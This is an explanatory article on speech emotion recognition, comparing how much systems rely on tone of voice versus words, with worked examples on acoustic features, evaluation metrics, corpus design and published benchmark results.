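# Tone of voice versus words in speech emotion recognition

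## Two kinds of emotional evidence in a spoken sentence

Speech emotion recognition (SER) is the task of predicting a speaker's emotion from recorded speech. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (Li, 2025) lists customer service, virtual assistants and mental health monitoring among the applications of SER. The words and the way the speaker says them both provide evidence of emotion. The two usually agree, so which one a system relies on matters mainly when they disagree.

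A speaker might say "Well done, now we're both trapped" warmly, to a friend who has just let a cabin door lock behind them, or angrily, to a companion whose recklessness has left them both stuck. The transcript is the same in both cases. A careful reader may suspect sarcasm from the mix of praise and bad news, but only the sound shows whether the speaker is amused or furious. The angry speaker might be loud and clipped and stress "done", while the warm one might speak softly, stretch the vowels and laugh partway through.

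The sentence comes from *When Tone and Words Disagree*, for which Huang, Lv and colleagues (2026) built a set of synthetic clips whose tone and words conflict. They include only the sarcastic version, and they label its tone "angry" and its words "happy". The second label is debatable, since being trapped is unpleasant. Somebody has to judge what emotion the words carry on their own, and that judgement can be unreliable. In *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same sentence in a follow-up benchmark and had a language model make that judgement.

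Lexical cues are the emotional information in the words, which a reader of the transcript would also have. Acoustic cues are everything in the sound except the identity of the words: pitch, loudness, timing, laughter, and voice quality (whether the voice is breathy or rough, for example). Many papers call the two kinds "semantic" and "paralinguistic". Prosody is a narrower term for the pitch, loudness and timing of speech across syllables and sentences. The physical counterpart of pitch is the fundamental frequency, or F0, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate; an F0 of 200 hertz means 200 cycles a second. The counterpart of loudness is energy, a measure of the strength of the sound wave. A program can compute F0 and energy without recognising any words.

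A system that takes only audio as input can still use words as well as tone, because words are sounds too and a large enough network can learn to pick them up. Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, concluded that their audio-only models did this without transcripts.

A conflict utterance is a sentence whose words suggest one emotion and whose tone suggests another. Sarcasm is the familiar example, but Huang and colleagues also wrote other kinds, such as a soldier telling his parents he loves them in a voice full of terror, someone announcing with secret joy that a tormentor has gone for good, and a man casually remarking that the building is on fire.

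### Emotion as a category and as a position

Researchers label emotion in two ways. The simpler one is to choose from a list, typically some version of the psychologist Paul Ekman's basic emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise), often with "neutral" added. The other is to place the emotion on continuous scales of arousal, from calm to excited, and valence, from negative to positive. Li places anger at high arousal and negative valence, and calm at low arousal and positive valence. *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* places joy at high arousal and positive valence, and sadness at low arousal and negative valence.

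| | Negative valence | Positive valence |
|---|---|---|
| **High arousal** | Anger | Happiness |
| **Low arousal** | Sadness | Calm |

These positions are typical, but a single category can span a range of them. Li gives the example of "hot" and "cold" anger, which both have negative valence but differ in arousal. A list with a single entry for anger would merge them. Some datasets add a third scale, dominance, from weak to strong.

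Anger and happiness are both in the top row of the table, so a system that detects only how excited a voice is cannot tell them apart. It also needs evidence of valence. Wagner and colleagues note that words have tended to be the better guide to valence, and tone the better guide to arousal.

Labels of both kinds usually come from listeners. For MSP-Podcast, a collection of more than 150,000 clips from public podcasts, at least five people judged each clip, choosing a category and rating arousal, valence and dominance from 1 to 7. Each clip's labels are the majority category and the average of each rating. They record how the speaker sounded to strangers who heard the words as well as the tone.

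The valence, arousal and dominance scales make it possible to measure how much words and voice conflict. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) give each utterance two positions on these scales, one for the words and one for the voice. They calculate the first by averaging human ratings of each word, taken from a dictionary, and use a neural network to estimate the second from the sound. They then convert the distance between the two positions into a disagreement score from 0 to 1, which had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human judgements.

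That is a decent match, though both positions are rough. The word position is an average over single words, so it misses sarcasm and negation. The voice position comes from a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained further on MSP-Podcast. Wagner and colleagues found that models trained this way draw on words to predict valence, so the "voice" position probably also contains some lexical evidence.

### Five kinds of system

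The oldest approach uses acoustic features that researchers choose by hand. A toolkit such as openSMILE measures pitch, energy and other properties over short stretches of the recording and summarises each with statistics such as its mean. A conventional classifier, often a support vector machine, then learns which patterns go with which emotion. One standard list of features for this purpose is eGeMAPS.

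Speech transformers, such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, are large neural networks that learn their own features. They first train on unlabelled recordings with parts masked, learning to identify what belongs in the gaps. Researchers then fine-tune them by continuing the training on a smaller set of clips with emotion labels. The larger models in the comparison by Wagner and colleagues have 317 million parameters, and one of them trained on 436,000 hours of speech before fine-tuning. Like systems with hand-chosen features, speech transformers are acoustic classifiers, which map sound directly to emotion labels without a transcript, but they have much more capacity to pick up words from the sound.

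A transcript classifier has the opposite limitation because its only input is text. The text comes from a human transcriber or from automatic speech recognition, whose errors can affect the classifier's output. Older versions counted words or looked up their emotional ratings, and newer ones use language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which represent each word in its context. If the warm and the angry "Well done" have the same transcript, the classifier has to give them the same label. It is therefore useful as a control, since its accuracy on a dataset shows how well emotion can be recognized from the words alone.

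Fusion systems use both channels and can merge their features at the start, combine two finished predictions at the end, or mix the two streams inside the network. *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that mixes them at several layers. In a typical component, WavLM processes the audio while the speech recogniser Whisper produces a transcript for RoBERTa. A small final classifier then weighs the outputs of 14 components. MEDUSA won the category task in a 2025 challenge at Interspeech, a speech technology conference.

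Audio language models, such as Qwen2-Audio, SALMONN and OpenAI's GPT-audio, join an audio encoder to a large language model so that users can ask about a recording in ordinary language. Recognizing emotion is one of many tasks these models perform, and their answers can depend on how the user words the question. In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) instructed the models they tested to judge by tone of voice only, ignore the meaning of the words, and reply with one of four emotions. Whether a model can follow such an instruction has to be tested. The input contains the full audio, but the encoder may discard much of the information about tone before it reaches the language model.

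### Accuracy, agreement and the two labels

For categories, the basic measure is accuracy, the share of clips for which the prediction matches the label. Accuracy means little without the chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 25% with four equally common emotions and 12.5% with eight. MEDUSA won its challenge with an accuracy of 43.2% on an eight-way test, a score that would be poor on a four-way test. The test also used natural speech, where listeners often disagree about the label.

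Accuracy can also flatter a system when some emotions are much more common than others, because a system that always gives the commonest answer collects that emotion's share for free. Researchers therefore often report macro-F1 as well. F1 scores a single emotion, and it is high only if the system both finds most of the angry clips, say, and is usually right when it answers "angry". Macro-F1 is the average over all the emotions, with rare ones counting as much as common ones. *Lessons Learnt* (2025), a paper on the same challenge, gives the organisers' baseline system an accuracy of 47.5% and a macro-F1 of only 0.330, the pattern to expect from a system that copes better with the common emotions than with the rare ones. (That test set was not the one behind MEDUSA's winning score, so the two accuracies do not compare.)

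Arousal and valence are numbers, so they need a different measure. The standard one is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC. With $p$ for the predictions and $q$ for the listeners' ratings, it is

$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\,r\,s_p\,s_q}{(m_p - m_q)^2 + s_p^2 + s_q^2}$$

where $r$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two, $s_p$ and $s_q$ are their standard deviations, and $m_p$ and $m_q$ are their means. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 1 means perfect agreement.

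*Evaluation of Error and Correlation-Based Loss Functions For Multitask Learning* (2020) explains that CCC has an advantage over ordinary correlation because it penalises predictions that are off in value. Suppose a system ranks every clip correctly but rates each one a point too high, and both sets of numbers have a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary correlation is 1, while the CCC is 2/(1 + 1 + 1), or about 0.67. CCC also penalises predictions that vary too little. If the means are equal and the ordinary correlation is still 1, predictions with half the spread of the ratings get a CCC of 0.8. A system that gives every clip the same rating gets 0. For a sense of typical values, *Lessons Learnt* lists the challenge baseline at 0.670 for arousal and 0.653 for valence.

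Each clip in a conflict test has two labels, so the test needs two scores. Voice-label accuracy is how often the prediction matches the emotion of the tone, and word-label accuracy is how often it matches the emotion of the words. (Corrêa and colleagues call these "target" and "proxy" accuracy.) For the angry "Well done", the answer "angry" counts towards the voice-label score and "happy" towards the word-label score. "Sad" counts towards neither, so a system with a low voice-label score may be bad at the task rather than following the words.

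Corrêa and colleagues had speech synthesisers produce each sentence in four tones, one of which matched the words. A system that always followed the words would score 100% on the word labels and 25% on the voice labels, because one clip in four matches. Blind guessing would also score 25% on the voice labels, so only the word-label score can distinguish a system that follows the words from one that is guessing.

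### Three claims about tone

Discussions of these systems tend to conflate three claims: that tone outweighs the words, that tone outweighs the speaker's intention, and that tone is the better evidence of what the speaker feels. Any one of them could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

To determine whether tone influences a system's predictions more than words do, researchers need to test it on utterances where the two conflict, or hold the words fixed and change the tone. High accuracy on ordinary recordings cannot settle the question, because tone and words mostly agree there and either would lead to the right label. The results apply only to the system tested, since there is no reason to expect a support vector machine trained on pitch statistics and an audio language model to behave alike.

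Sarcasm is a bad test of whether a classifier follows the speaker's tone or intention, because the two agree. Someone who says "Well done" in an angry voice wants the listener to hear the anger, so a classifier that labels the sentence "angry" contradicts the words but matches the intention. To separate tone from intention, a researcher needs an independent record of what the speaker was trying to express and a recording that sounds different from it. An actor who is told to play anger but laughs while speaking provides both. If a classifier labels that recording "happy", it has followed the sound rather than the intention. If the actor's lines are emotionally neutral, the result is very little evidence of whether the classifier favors tone over words.

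Scores on conflict tests don't directly test the claim about what speakers feel. Testing it requires a measure of the speaker's emotion that depends on neither the words nor the tone of the sentence, such as the speaker's own report at the time. Acted speech doesn't provide this, since an actor playing rage need not be angry. Listeners' labels don't either, because they record the listener's impression. Synthetic speech can't provide it at all, because there is no speaker to have the feeling.

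Huang and colleagues nonetheless write of "a speaker's true emotion, conveyed through acoustic cues", giving the example of a flat "Congratulations on your promotion!" that reveals envy. This is plausible for people, but the clips in the study come from a speech synthesiser, which has no emotion to convey. The 12 experts who vetted the clips checked whether the intended tone came across. Their check establishes that a clip sounds angry, for example, which is all a test of tone against words requires.

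Huang and colleagues also warn that a system able to infer true emotions despite the words could be used for surveillance or interrogation. A police force that bought one because of its conflict-test scores would be relying on the claim about feeling, but those scores are evidence only for the claim about words. For example, the clip of a man casually mentioning that the building is on fire is labeled "neutral" because that is how he sounds. A real person could say the same thing in the same voice while terrified, and the words would then be a better guide to the person's feelings than the tone.

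## How pitch and loudness become an emotion prediction

The steps from sound to prediction are easiest to follow in a classifier that uses hand-chosen features. eGeMAPS, the extended version of the Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set, is a convenient example because it has only 88 features, while some other sets have more than 6,000. Eyben, Scherer and colleagues (2016), who describe it in *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS) for Voice Research*, favoured features that reflect bodily changes in voice production and that had worked well in earlier studies.

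### From the sound wave to 88 numbers

The program cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, because pitch and loudness change over a sentence but stay nearly constant for a few hundredths of a second. It uses 60-millisecond frames to measure pitch and 20-millisecond frames for most other purposes, and a new frame starts every 10 milliseconds. A three-second sentence therefore gives about 300 frames.

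Vocal folds vibrating at 200 hertz also produce energy at 400, 600, 800 hertz and so on, and the program uses this pattern to find F0. It computes the frame's spectrum, which is the distribution of energy over frequencies. For each candidate F0, it adds up the energy at the first 15 multiples, giving each multiple 15% less weight than the one before. The true F0 should get a high total because its multiples coincide with the peaks in the spectrum. A single frame can still be ambiguous, often between two pitches an octave apart, so the program keeps up to six candidates between 55 and 1,000 hertz. It then looks for the most likely path through the candidates of successive frames, which removes most sudden jumps. Silences and sounds such as "s" have no clear harmonic pattern and get no F0. Finally, the program converts hertz to semitones, the steps of a musical scale.

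The basic measure of energy is the root mean square. For a frame with samples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n^2}$$

Four samples of 0.1, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.3 give an energy of about 0.22. Doubling every sample doubles the energy, whether the speaker raised her voice or someone turned up the microphone. eGeMAPS includes average energy as one feature and otherwise uses an estimate of perceived loudness. To estimate loudness, the program splits the spectrum into 26 bands, weights them by the ear's sensitivity, compresses each one with a cube root and adds them up.

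Other measurements describe voice quality. Jitter is the average difference in length between neighbouring cycles of the vocal folds, divided by the average cycle length, so cycles that alternate between 5.0 and 5.1 milliseconds have a jitter of about 2%. Shimmer is the same calculation for the peak height of each cycle. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular part of the sound with the noise and tends to be low in a breathy voice.

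Spectral measures describe how energy is divided between low and high frequencies. The alpha ratio, for example, compares the energy below 1,000 hertz with the energy between 1,000 and 5,000 hertz. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, summarise the shape of the whole spectrum. The first few describe its broad outline, and the later ones describe its fine detail. eGeMAPS includes only the first four. Eyben and colleagues presume that the later ones are more useful for identifying speech sounds than for describing the voice, so leaving them out also removes much of the information about words.

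At this point the three-second sentence has 25 measurements for each of its 300 frames. The program replaces them with statistics over the whole sentence. For most measurements, it computes a mean and a measure of relative spread. For pitch and loudness, it computes ten statistics each, including percentiles and the average steepness of rises and falls, so these two directly account for 20 of the 88 features. A few more features describe timing, such as the number of loudness peaks per second. The features lose most of the order of events, and nobody could reconstruct the words "Well done, now we're both trapped" from them.

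Before training a classifier, Eyben and colleagues standardised each feature for each speaker by subtracting that speaker's mean and dividing by that speaker's standard deviation. This matters because an F0 of 195 hertz is high for most men and ordinary for most women. This method requires several recordings of the same person, which a customer service line does not have when somebody rings for the first time.

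The classifier in their tests was a support vector machine. In its simplest form, this multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. None of the features represents what the speaker said or meant. The sign of the total decides between two classes, such as high and low arousal. If mean pitch has a large positive weight, a raised pitch moves the prediction towards high arousal.

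### What each emotion does to the voice

In *An acoustic study of emotions expressed in speech*, Yildirim, Bulut and colleagues (2004) recorded an actress speaking 112 sentences in four emotions. The sentences, such as "I am going shopping", suited all four. The table gives the mean F0 and the spectral balance (the sound's average frequency, weighted by strength). Standard deviations are in brackets.

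| Emotion | Mean F0 (Hz) | Spectral balance (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 188 (49) | 1,190 (357) |
| Sad | 195 (66) | 1,244 (426) |
| Angry | 233 (84) | 1,484 (522) |
| Happy | 237 (83) | 1,449 (458) |

Anger raised the speaker's pitch by 3.7 semitones above neutral speech, and happiness raised it by 4.0. Both emotions also increased her voice's energy and moved the sound towards higher frequencies. Sad speech had the lowest energy and longer pauses between words.

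One actress is a small sample, but the similarity between anger and happiness agrees with earlier work. Reviews cited by Yildirim and colleagues associate both with high pitch, a wide pitch range and fast speech. The same reviews associate sadness with a lower pitch than neutral speech, but this actress's pitch rose slightly in sad speech.

Voice quality also helps distinguish some emotions. Wang, Lee and Ma (2018), in *Within and Across-Language Comparison of Vocal Emotions in Mandarin and English*, used an electroglottograph, a device that measures contact between the vocal folds during speech. In both languages, angry speech resembled a tense voice and fearful speech resembled a breathy one. Happy speech in Mandarin was much like ordinary phonation.

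### Why classifiers confuse anger with happiness

Emotional arousal changes muscle tension, including in the muscles that produce the voice. A speaker who pushes air harder through tenser vocal folds sounds louder and higher. Rage and delight can both have this effect, so pitch and loudness indicate arousal better than valence.

Eyben and colleagues' classifiers were better at telling high from low arousal than positive from negative valence. With eGeMAPS, they scored 79.7% on arousal and 66.4% on valence, averaged over five datasets. Each score is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%. With a set of 6,373 features, the valence score was only slightly higher, at 67.2%.

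Yildirim and colleagues trained a linear classifier on pitch, energy, duration and spectral balance. It labelled 42 of the 112 angry sentences "happy" and 31 of the 112 happy sentences "angry". Regrouping their results by arousal shows that the classifier put 93% of all the sentences in the correct pair, either angry and happy (high-arousal) or neutral and sad (low-arousal). Among the angry and happy sentences that it put in the correct pair, it chose the right emotion 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

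Human listeners did better on the angry sentences, mistaking them for happy ones in only 2 of 100 judgements. The words can't have helped them much, so the recordings probably contained evidence of valence that the features missed. Some of that evidence may come from how the vocal folds move. In Wang, Lee and Ma's Mandarin recordings, anger and happiness hardly differed on most of the spectral measures, but they differed in the share of each vibration cycle during which the folds touch. The researchers measured that share with an electroglottograph, and an ordinary microphone gives only indirect evidence of it.

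### English and Mandarin

Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, so its speakers have less freedom to use it for emotion. Wang, Lee and Ma found that pitch shifted significantly more from neutral to emotional speech in English than in Mandarin. Speech rate and some measures of voice quality varied more in Mandarin, perhaps to compensate for the restriction on pitch. The study had only five speakers of each language, but a later study with a different method found a similar contrast. In *Modeling the acoustic profiles of vocal emotions*, Fenqi Wang (2025) trained classifiers on 6,373 features and ranked the features by usefulness. Pitch features ranked highest in American English, while MFCCs, shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise ratio were more important in Mandarin.

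A classifier that has learned from English recordings to rely on pitch may therefore do worse on Mandarin. But valence is probably hard to predict in both languages. When Wang grouped the recordings by acoustic similarity, happy speech was grouped with surprised speech, and sad speech with neutral. Mandarin listeners labelled 38% of the surprised sentences "happy".

### How much pitch and energy contribute

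The most direct way to measure a feature's contribution is to train a classifier with it and without it. Yildirim and colleagues did this for groups of features, with four emotions and a chance level of 25%:

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Spectral balance | 40.2% |
| Duration | 44.4% |
| F0 | 50.9% |
| Energy | 55.4% |
| F0 and energy | 64.7% |
| All four | 67.0% |

Pitch and energy together performed nearly as well as the full set. Yildirim and colleagues mention no separate test set, so all of these figures may be too high, but comparing them is still informative for this speaker.

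Kaloga and Kodrasi (2025), in *Towards interpretable emotion recognition*, looked for features that matter across many conditions. They trained four kinds of classifier on six datasets in four languages, starting with 6,373 features, and combined the resulting rankings of feature importance. The top 6% of features matched the full set's performance on every dataset. F0 and a loudness measure were among the most common sources of these features, along with MFCCs and the harmonics-to-noise ratio.

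These counts show how often a measurement was useful, not how much accuracy would fall without it. If two features carry the same information, a classifier may assign all the importance to one or split it between them. Kaloga and Kodrasi used several models and datasets partly to reduce this problem. Five of the six datasets use neutral or meaningless text, so the rankings are weak evidence of how the same features would compare with emotional words.

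The ranking also depends on the emotion. In *Explaining Deep Learning Embeddings for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Dixit, Catania and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on eGeMAPS to separate one emotion at a time from neutral speech. They then used SHAP, which estimates how much each feature changes a prediction. Energy features mattered most for anger and timing features for disgust. Comparing each emotion with neutral speech favours features that reflect arousal, since angry speech is usually louder than neutral speech. The comparison can't show which features separate anger from joy. In *Explainable Transformer-CNN Fusion for Noise-Robust Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), SHAP ranked an MFCC above simple energy measures when a neural network identified fear.

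Pitch and loudness contribute much less when the system also has a transcript. *VowelPrompt* (Wang, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model the transcript and written descriptions of the pitch, loudness and length of the vowels. On MELD, a set of clips from the television series *Friends*, adding the descriptions raised the F1 score from 67.4 to 69.6. Removing any one of the six kinds of description lowered the score by about half a point.

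Wang and colleagues also attached the descriptions to the wrong sentences, and F1 fell from 68.9 to 41.7. This is far below the model's score from transcripts alone, so the fall mostly measures the harm from wrong descriptions, although Wang and colleagues take it as evidence that the system depends heavily on prosody. The gain of about two points with correct descriptions is a better estimate of how much they help.

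### Adding up the evidence from words and voice

Evidence from two channels can be combined with likelihood ratios. If a certain tone of voice is 20 times as common in happy speech as in angry speech, it favours happiness 20 to 1. With $H$ for happiness, $A$ for anger, $w$ for the words and $v$ for the voice, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(H \mid w,v)}{P(A \mid w,v)} = \log\frac{P(H)}{P(A)} + \log\frac{P(w \mid H)}{P(w \mid A)} + \log\frac{P(v \mid H)}{P(v \mid A)}$$

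The first term on the right is the prior, meaning how common the two emotions are before any evidence is considered. The other two terms are the contributions of the words and the voice. The equation assumes that the words and the voice are independent once the emotion is known.

Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that happiness and anger are equally common and are the only options. The words are 3 times as likely from an angry speaker as from a happy one, and the tone of voice is 20 times as likely from a happy speaker as from an angry one. In natural logarithms, the prior contributes 0 to the log odds of happiness, the words −1.10 and the voice +3.00. The total is 1.90, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 3, or a probability of happiness of about 87%. With the words alone, the prediction would have been anger, with a probability of 75%.

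Now suppose the words are neutral, or equally common in both emotions. Their ratio is 1 to 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the total is the voice's 3.00 and the probability of happiness is about 95%. That is only eight percentage points higher than with the angry words in the first case.

The voice outweighs the words here because its ratio is larger, and a system that adds evidence in this way doesn't give either channel extra weight by design. Whether 20 to 1 is realistic depends on the emotions being compared. In the results of Yildirim and colleagues, the classifier labelled 68 of the happy sentences and 42 of the angry ones "happy", so that label favours happiness over anger by only 1.6 to 1. Words that favoured anger 3 to 1 would outweigh it, leaving a 65% probability of anger. The classifier gave the same label to just 5 of the sad sentences, so the ratio of happiness to sadness is almost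 14 to 1. Ordinary pitch and energy can thus outweigh fairly strong words when the two emotions differ in arousal. When the choice is between anger and happiness, outweighing such words takes more distinctive vocal evidence, such as laughter.

Wang and colleagues ran a swap test that allows a rough comparison of prosody and words in a working system. They took happy and sad sentences from IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations, and exchanged the descriptions of the vowels. The system labeled happy transcripts "happy" 81% of the time with happy prosody and 54% with sad prosody. For sad transcripts, the figures were 51% with happy prosody and 28% with sad prosody. Changing either the prosody or the words from sad to happy multiplied the odds of a "happy" label by about 3 to 4, so the two had similar weight, even though happiness and sadness differ in arousal.

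The independence assumption often fails. For example, friends teasing each other say insulting things in a laughing voice. Insults may be rare in happy speech overall but fairly common in happy speech with laughter. If so, an insult said with a laugh is weaker evidence of anger than its usual ratio suggests, and simple addition underestimates the probability of happiness. When an insult comes with a bitter laugh, simple addition overestimates that probability, because the laugh is weaker evidence of happiness than usual.

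Sentence type can also affect the evidence, because questions often raise the pitch whatever the speaker's emotion. In *The perception of parallel encoded emotional and linguistic prosody in Mandarin Chinese*, Zhang and Li played neutral and angry statements and questions to 22 Mandarin speakers. The listeners recognised neutral emotion in 98% of the statements but only 72% of the questions, and anger in 50% of the statements but 78% of the questions. The researchers had equalised the volume of the recordings, which may partly explain why angry statements were so hard to recognise. If the wording identifies a sentence as a question, a high pitch should count for less as evidence of emotion.

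Adding scores also misleads when it counts the same evidence twice. Pitch and energy rise and fall together, and Yildirim and colleagues found that the link was stronger in angry and happy speech than in neutral speech. Treating them as independent evidence would exaggerate the case for high arousal. Double counting also occurs if the "voice" score comes from a speech transformer that encodes some of the words. Adding a transcript score then counts those words again and makes the system too confident whenever the words and tone agree.

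## How training data teach a classifier to ignore the words

A classifier gets its likelihood ratios from its training recordings. If happy and angry speakers in those recordings say the same things equally often, the ratio for the words is 1 to 1, and the classifier learns to give them no weight. Several of the most widely used collections of emotional speech, known as corpora, were designed this way.

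### The same sentences in every emotion

*The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018) describes recordings of 24 actors hired in Toronto. Each actor spoke two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", in eight emotions: neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, disgusted and surprised. Both sentences have seven syllables, and their words are about equally common and familiar. The actors performed every emotion except neutral at two intensities and recorded each version twice, which makes 60 spoken clips per actor and 1,440 in all.

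CREMA-D, which Cao, Cooper and colleagues created, uses the same design, with 7,442 clips of 91 actors speaking 12 sentences in six emotions. Speakers in EmoDB, a German corpus, and ESD, which covers English and Mandarin, also repeat the same texts in each emotion. The design suits psychologists who study the voice, because if the angry clips had angry words, a listener could identify the emotion without attending to the voice.

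*FedEmoNet* (2026) trained its system on EmoDB and RAVDESS and ran the final test on CREMA-D. Testing on a different corpus is a good way to check whether a system works with new actors and microphones. But all three corpora use fixed sentences, so the test can't show whether the system uses emotional words.

### Why the words carry no information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the sentence $W$ and the emotion $E$, it is

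$$I(W;E) = \sum_{w,e} P(w,e)\,\log_2 \frac{P(w,e)}{P(w)\,P(e)}$$

RAVDESS has 192 happy clips, 96 for each sentence. The probability that a randomly chosen clip is happy and uses the kids sentence is therefore 96/1,440, or 1/15. The probability of the kids sentence is 1/2 and the probability of happiness is 192/1,440, or 2/15, so their product is also 1/15. The fraction in the formula therefore equals 1, and its logarithm is 0. The same is true of the other emotions, including neutral, which has half as many clips because it has only one intensity but is also split evenly between the sentences. Every term in the sum is 0, so knowing the sentence removes none of the 2.97 bits of uncertainty about the emotion.

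A transcript classifier can do no better on RAVDESS than by giving the same answer every time. If that answer is any emotion except neutral, its accuracy is 13.3%.

A classifier that also has the sound $v$ should choose the emotion with the highest value of

$$P(e \mid w,v) \propto P(e)\,P(w \mid e)\,P(v \mid e,w)$$

The middle term is 1/2 for every emotion, so it has no effect on the choice. The words do affect the last term, because "kids" and "dogs" contain different vowels, which change the spectrum whatever the speaker's emotion. Identifying the sentence could therefore slightly help a classifier interpret the sound, but treating any word as happy or sad wouldn't help. RAVDESS also has no examples of words like "trapped" or "congratulations", so a classifier trained on it can't learn which emotions they suggest.

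The result is exact only if the label is the emotion the actor was told to express. If the labels come from listeners, they may find one sentence slightly sadder than the other, and the words then carry a little information about the label.

Livingstone and Russo also describe a corpus with the opposite design, eNTERFACE'05. Its 42 speakers expressed six emotions, with five different sentences for each emotion, so the sentence determines the emotion. If the emotions are equally common, the mutual information between sentence and emotion is $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58 bits, the maximum possible for six emotions. A transcript classifier could memorise the 30 sentences and score 100% on new speakers without learning anything general about emotional language.

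### A laboratory method and a general belief

Researchers had long asked subjects to say an identical sentence in different emotions, which left only the voice to vary. Seppi, Batliner and colleagues suggest in *Word Accent and Emotion* that this design may have created the impression that people signal emotion mainly through acoustics. In the 2010 review *Recognising Realistic Emotions and Affect in Speech*, Schuller, Batliner and colleagues write that linguistic features are normally worthless on scripted data but can become much more important as speech gets closer to everyday conversation.

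Part of this argument follows from the design of the experiments, since an experiment that uses the same words for every emotion can't detect any contribution from the words. The claim that researchers then generalised from such experiments to all speech is plausible, but neither paper tests it. The argument also doesn't establish how much the words contribute in ordinary speech.

Seppi and colleagues' own experiment used recordings of 51 German schoolchildren giving commands to a robot dog, which sometimes disobeyed. The children used few different words, so a classifier could have learned which words they said when they were annoyed, even from acoustic features alone. The researchers therefore tested prosodic and spectral features separately, expecting the prosodic ones to depend less on the words. With both kinds of feature, stressed syllables were better evidence of emotion than unstressed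 ones. Seppi and colleagues acknowledge that this may simply be because stressed syllables are longer. Even so, tone of voice doesn't convey emotion evenly across a sentence, and how strongly it does so depends partly on the words.

### Corpora in which the words vary

In conversation, people choose words that fit their emotions. IEMOCAP contains about 12 hours of scripted and improvised dialogue, performed in pairs by ten actors. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) gives its size as 151 conversations and 10,039 utterances. MELD has about 13,000 utterances from *Friends*. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues spent ten years building MSP-Podcast, which contains more than 400 hours of speech from podcasts (*The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, 2025).

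Pepino, Riera and colleagues compared sound and words on two of these corpora in *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features* (2024). They measured average recall for four emotions, which is the share of each emotion's clips that the system labels correctly, averaged over the emotions. Random guessing gives 25%.

| Input | IEMOCAP | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|
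| Sound | 56.0% | 45.7% |
| Words (BERT) | 55.2% | 51.0% |
| Both (best version) | 65.1% | 59.1% |

The words were about as useful as the sound on IEMOCAP and more useful on MSP-Podcast. Combining them scored eight or nine points higher than the better of the two alone, so each must contain evidence that the other lacks. The sound model was a small network using pitch, loudness, voice quality and MFCCs. A speech transformer would probably have done better, so the words may not be more useful than the sound on podcasts in newer systems.

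Pepino and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of testing on IEMOCAP, where different pairs of actors perform the same scripts. Most researchers keep the test speakers out of the training data, but other actors still speak the same scripted lines there, so a transcript classifier can memorise which emotion goes with which line. When they kept the test script out as well, the text models' scores fell clearly, while the sound models' scores hardly changed. They think this explains why earlier studies found text to be far better than sound on IEMOCAP. The table uses the stricter test.

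The speech in MSP-Podcast is spontaneous, but the clips are not a random sample. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) describes how the compilers used machine-learning algorithms to find emotional passages. If those algorithms relied on sound, the corpus contains too many clips with an obviously emotional voice, which would make tone look more informative than it is in podcasts generally.

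### Words against sound on MELD

In *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, Combei (2025) set out to challenge the view that how people speak matters more than what they say. The study compared two systems on MELD's seven emotions. The acoustic system passed each recording through a version of wav2vec 2.0 with about two billion parameters and averaged the output over time. The lexical system transcribed the recording with Whisper, processed the transcript with the language model DeBERTa, and averaged the output over the words. In each system, a small classifier of the same design predicted the emotion from the average. Combei trained only these classifiers.

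The lexical system had a weighted F1 of 51.5% on the test set, and the acoustic system had 49.3%. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for each emotion in proportion to how common that emotion is, so on MELD it depends heavily on neutral speech, which makes up 1,256 of the 2,610 test clips. A system that always predicted "neutral" would score about 31%.

The 2.2-point gap could be due to chance, so it is too small to establish that the lexical system is better. A score near 50% on 2,610 clips has a standard error of about one point, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points if the systems' mistakes are unrelated, and somewhat less if they tend to fail on the same clips. Combei reports no error bars or repeated training runs, and Pepino and colleagues found that changing only the random starting values often changed the ranking of their systems. Combei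 did choose the best layer of each network on a separate development set, which avoids one common source of inflated test scores.

The lexical score rose to 60.9% when MELD's own transcripts replaced Whisper's. That is about 12 points above the best acoustic score, far more than sampling error could explain. Combei attributes the rise to the absence of transcription errors. Punctuation may also have helped, because MELD's transcripts contain lines such as "Really?!" and "Yeah!!", where the punctuation records some of the tone. Part of the gain may therefore not come from the words.

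An earlier comparison supports this. In the paper that introduced the MELD corpus, Poria, Hazarika and colleagues (2018) reported a weighted F1 of 57.0% from text, 41.8% from sound and 60.3% from both. The gap between text and sound was largest for joy, with an F1 of 50% from text and 13% from sound, compared with 41% and 35% for anger. Their sound features came from openSMILE. Such features indicate arousal better than valence, so one would expect them to do poorly on joy.

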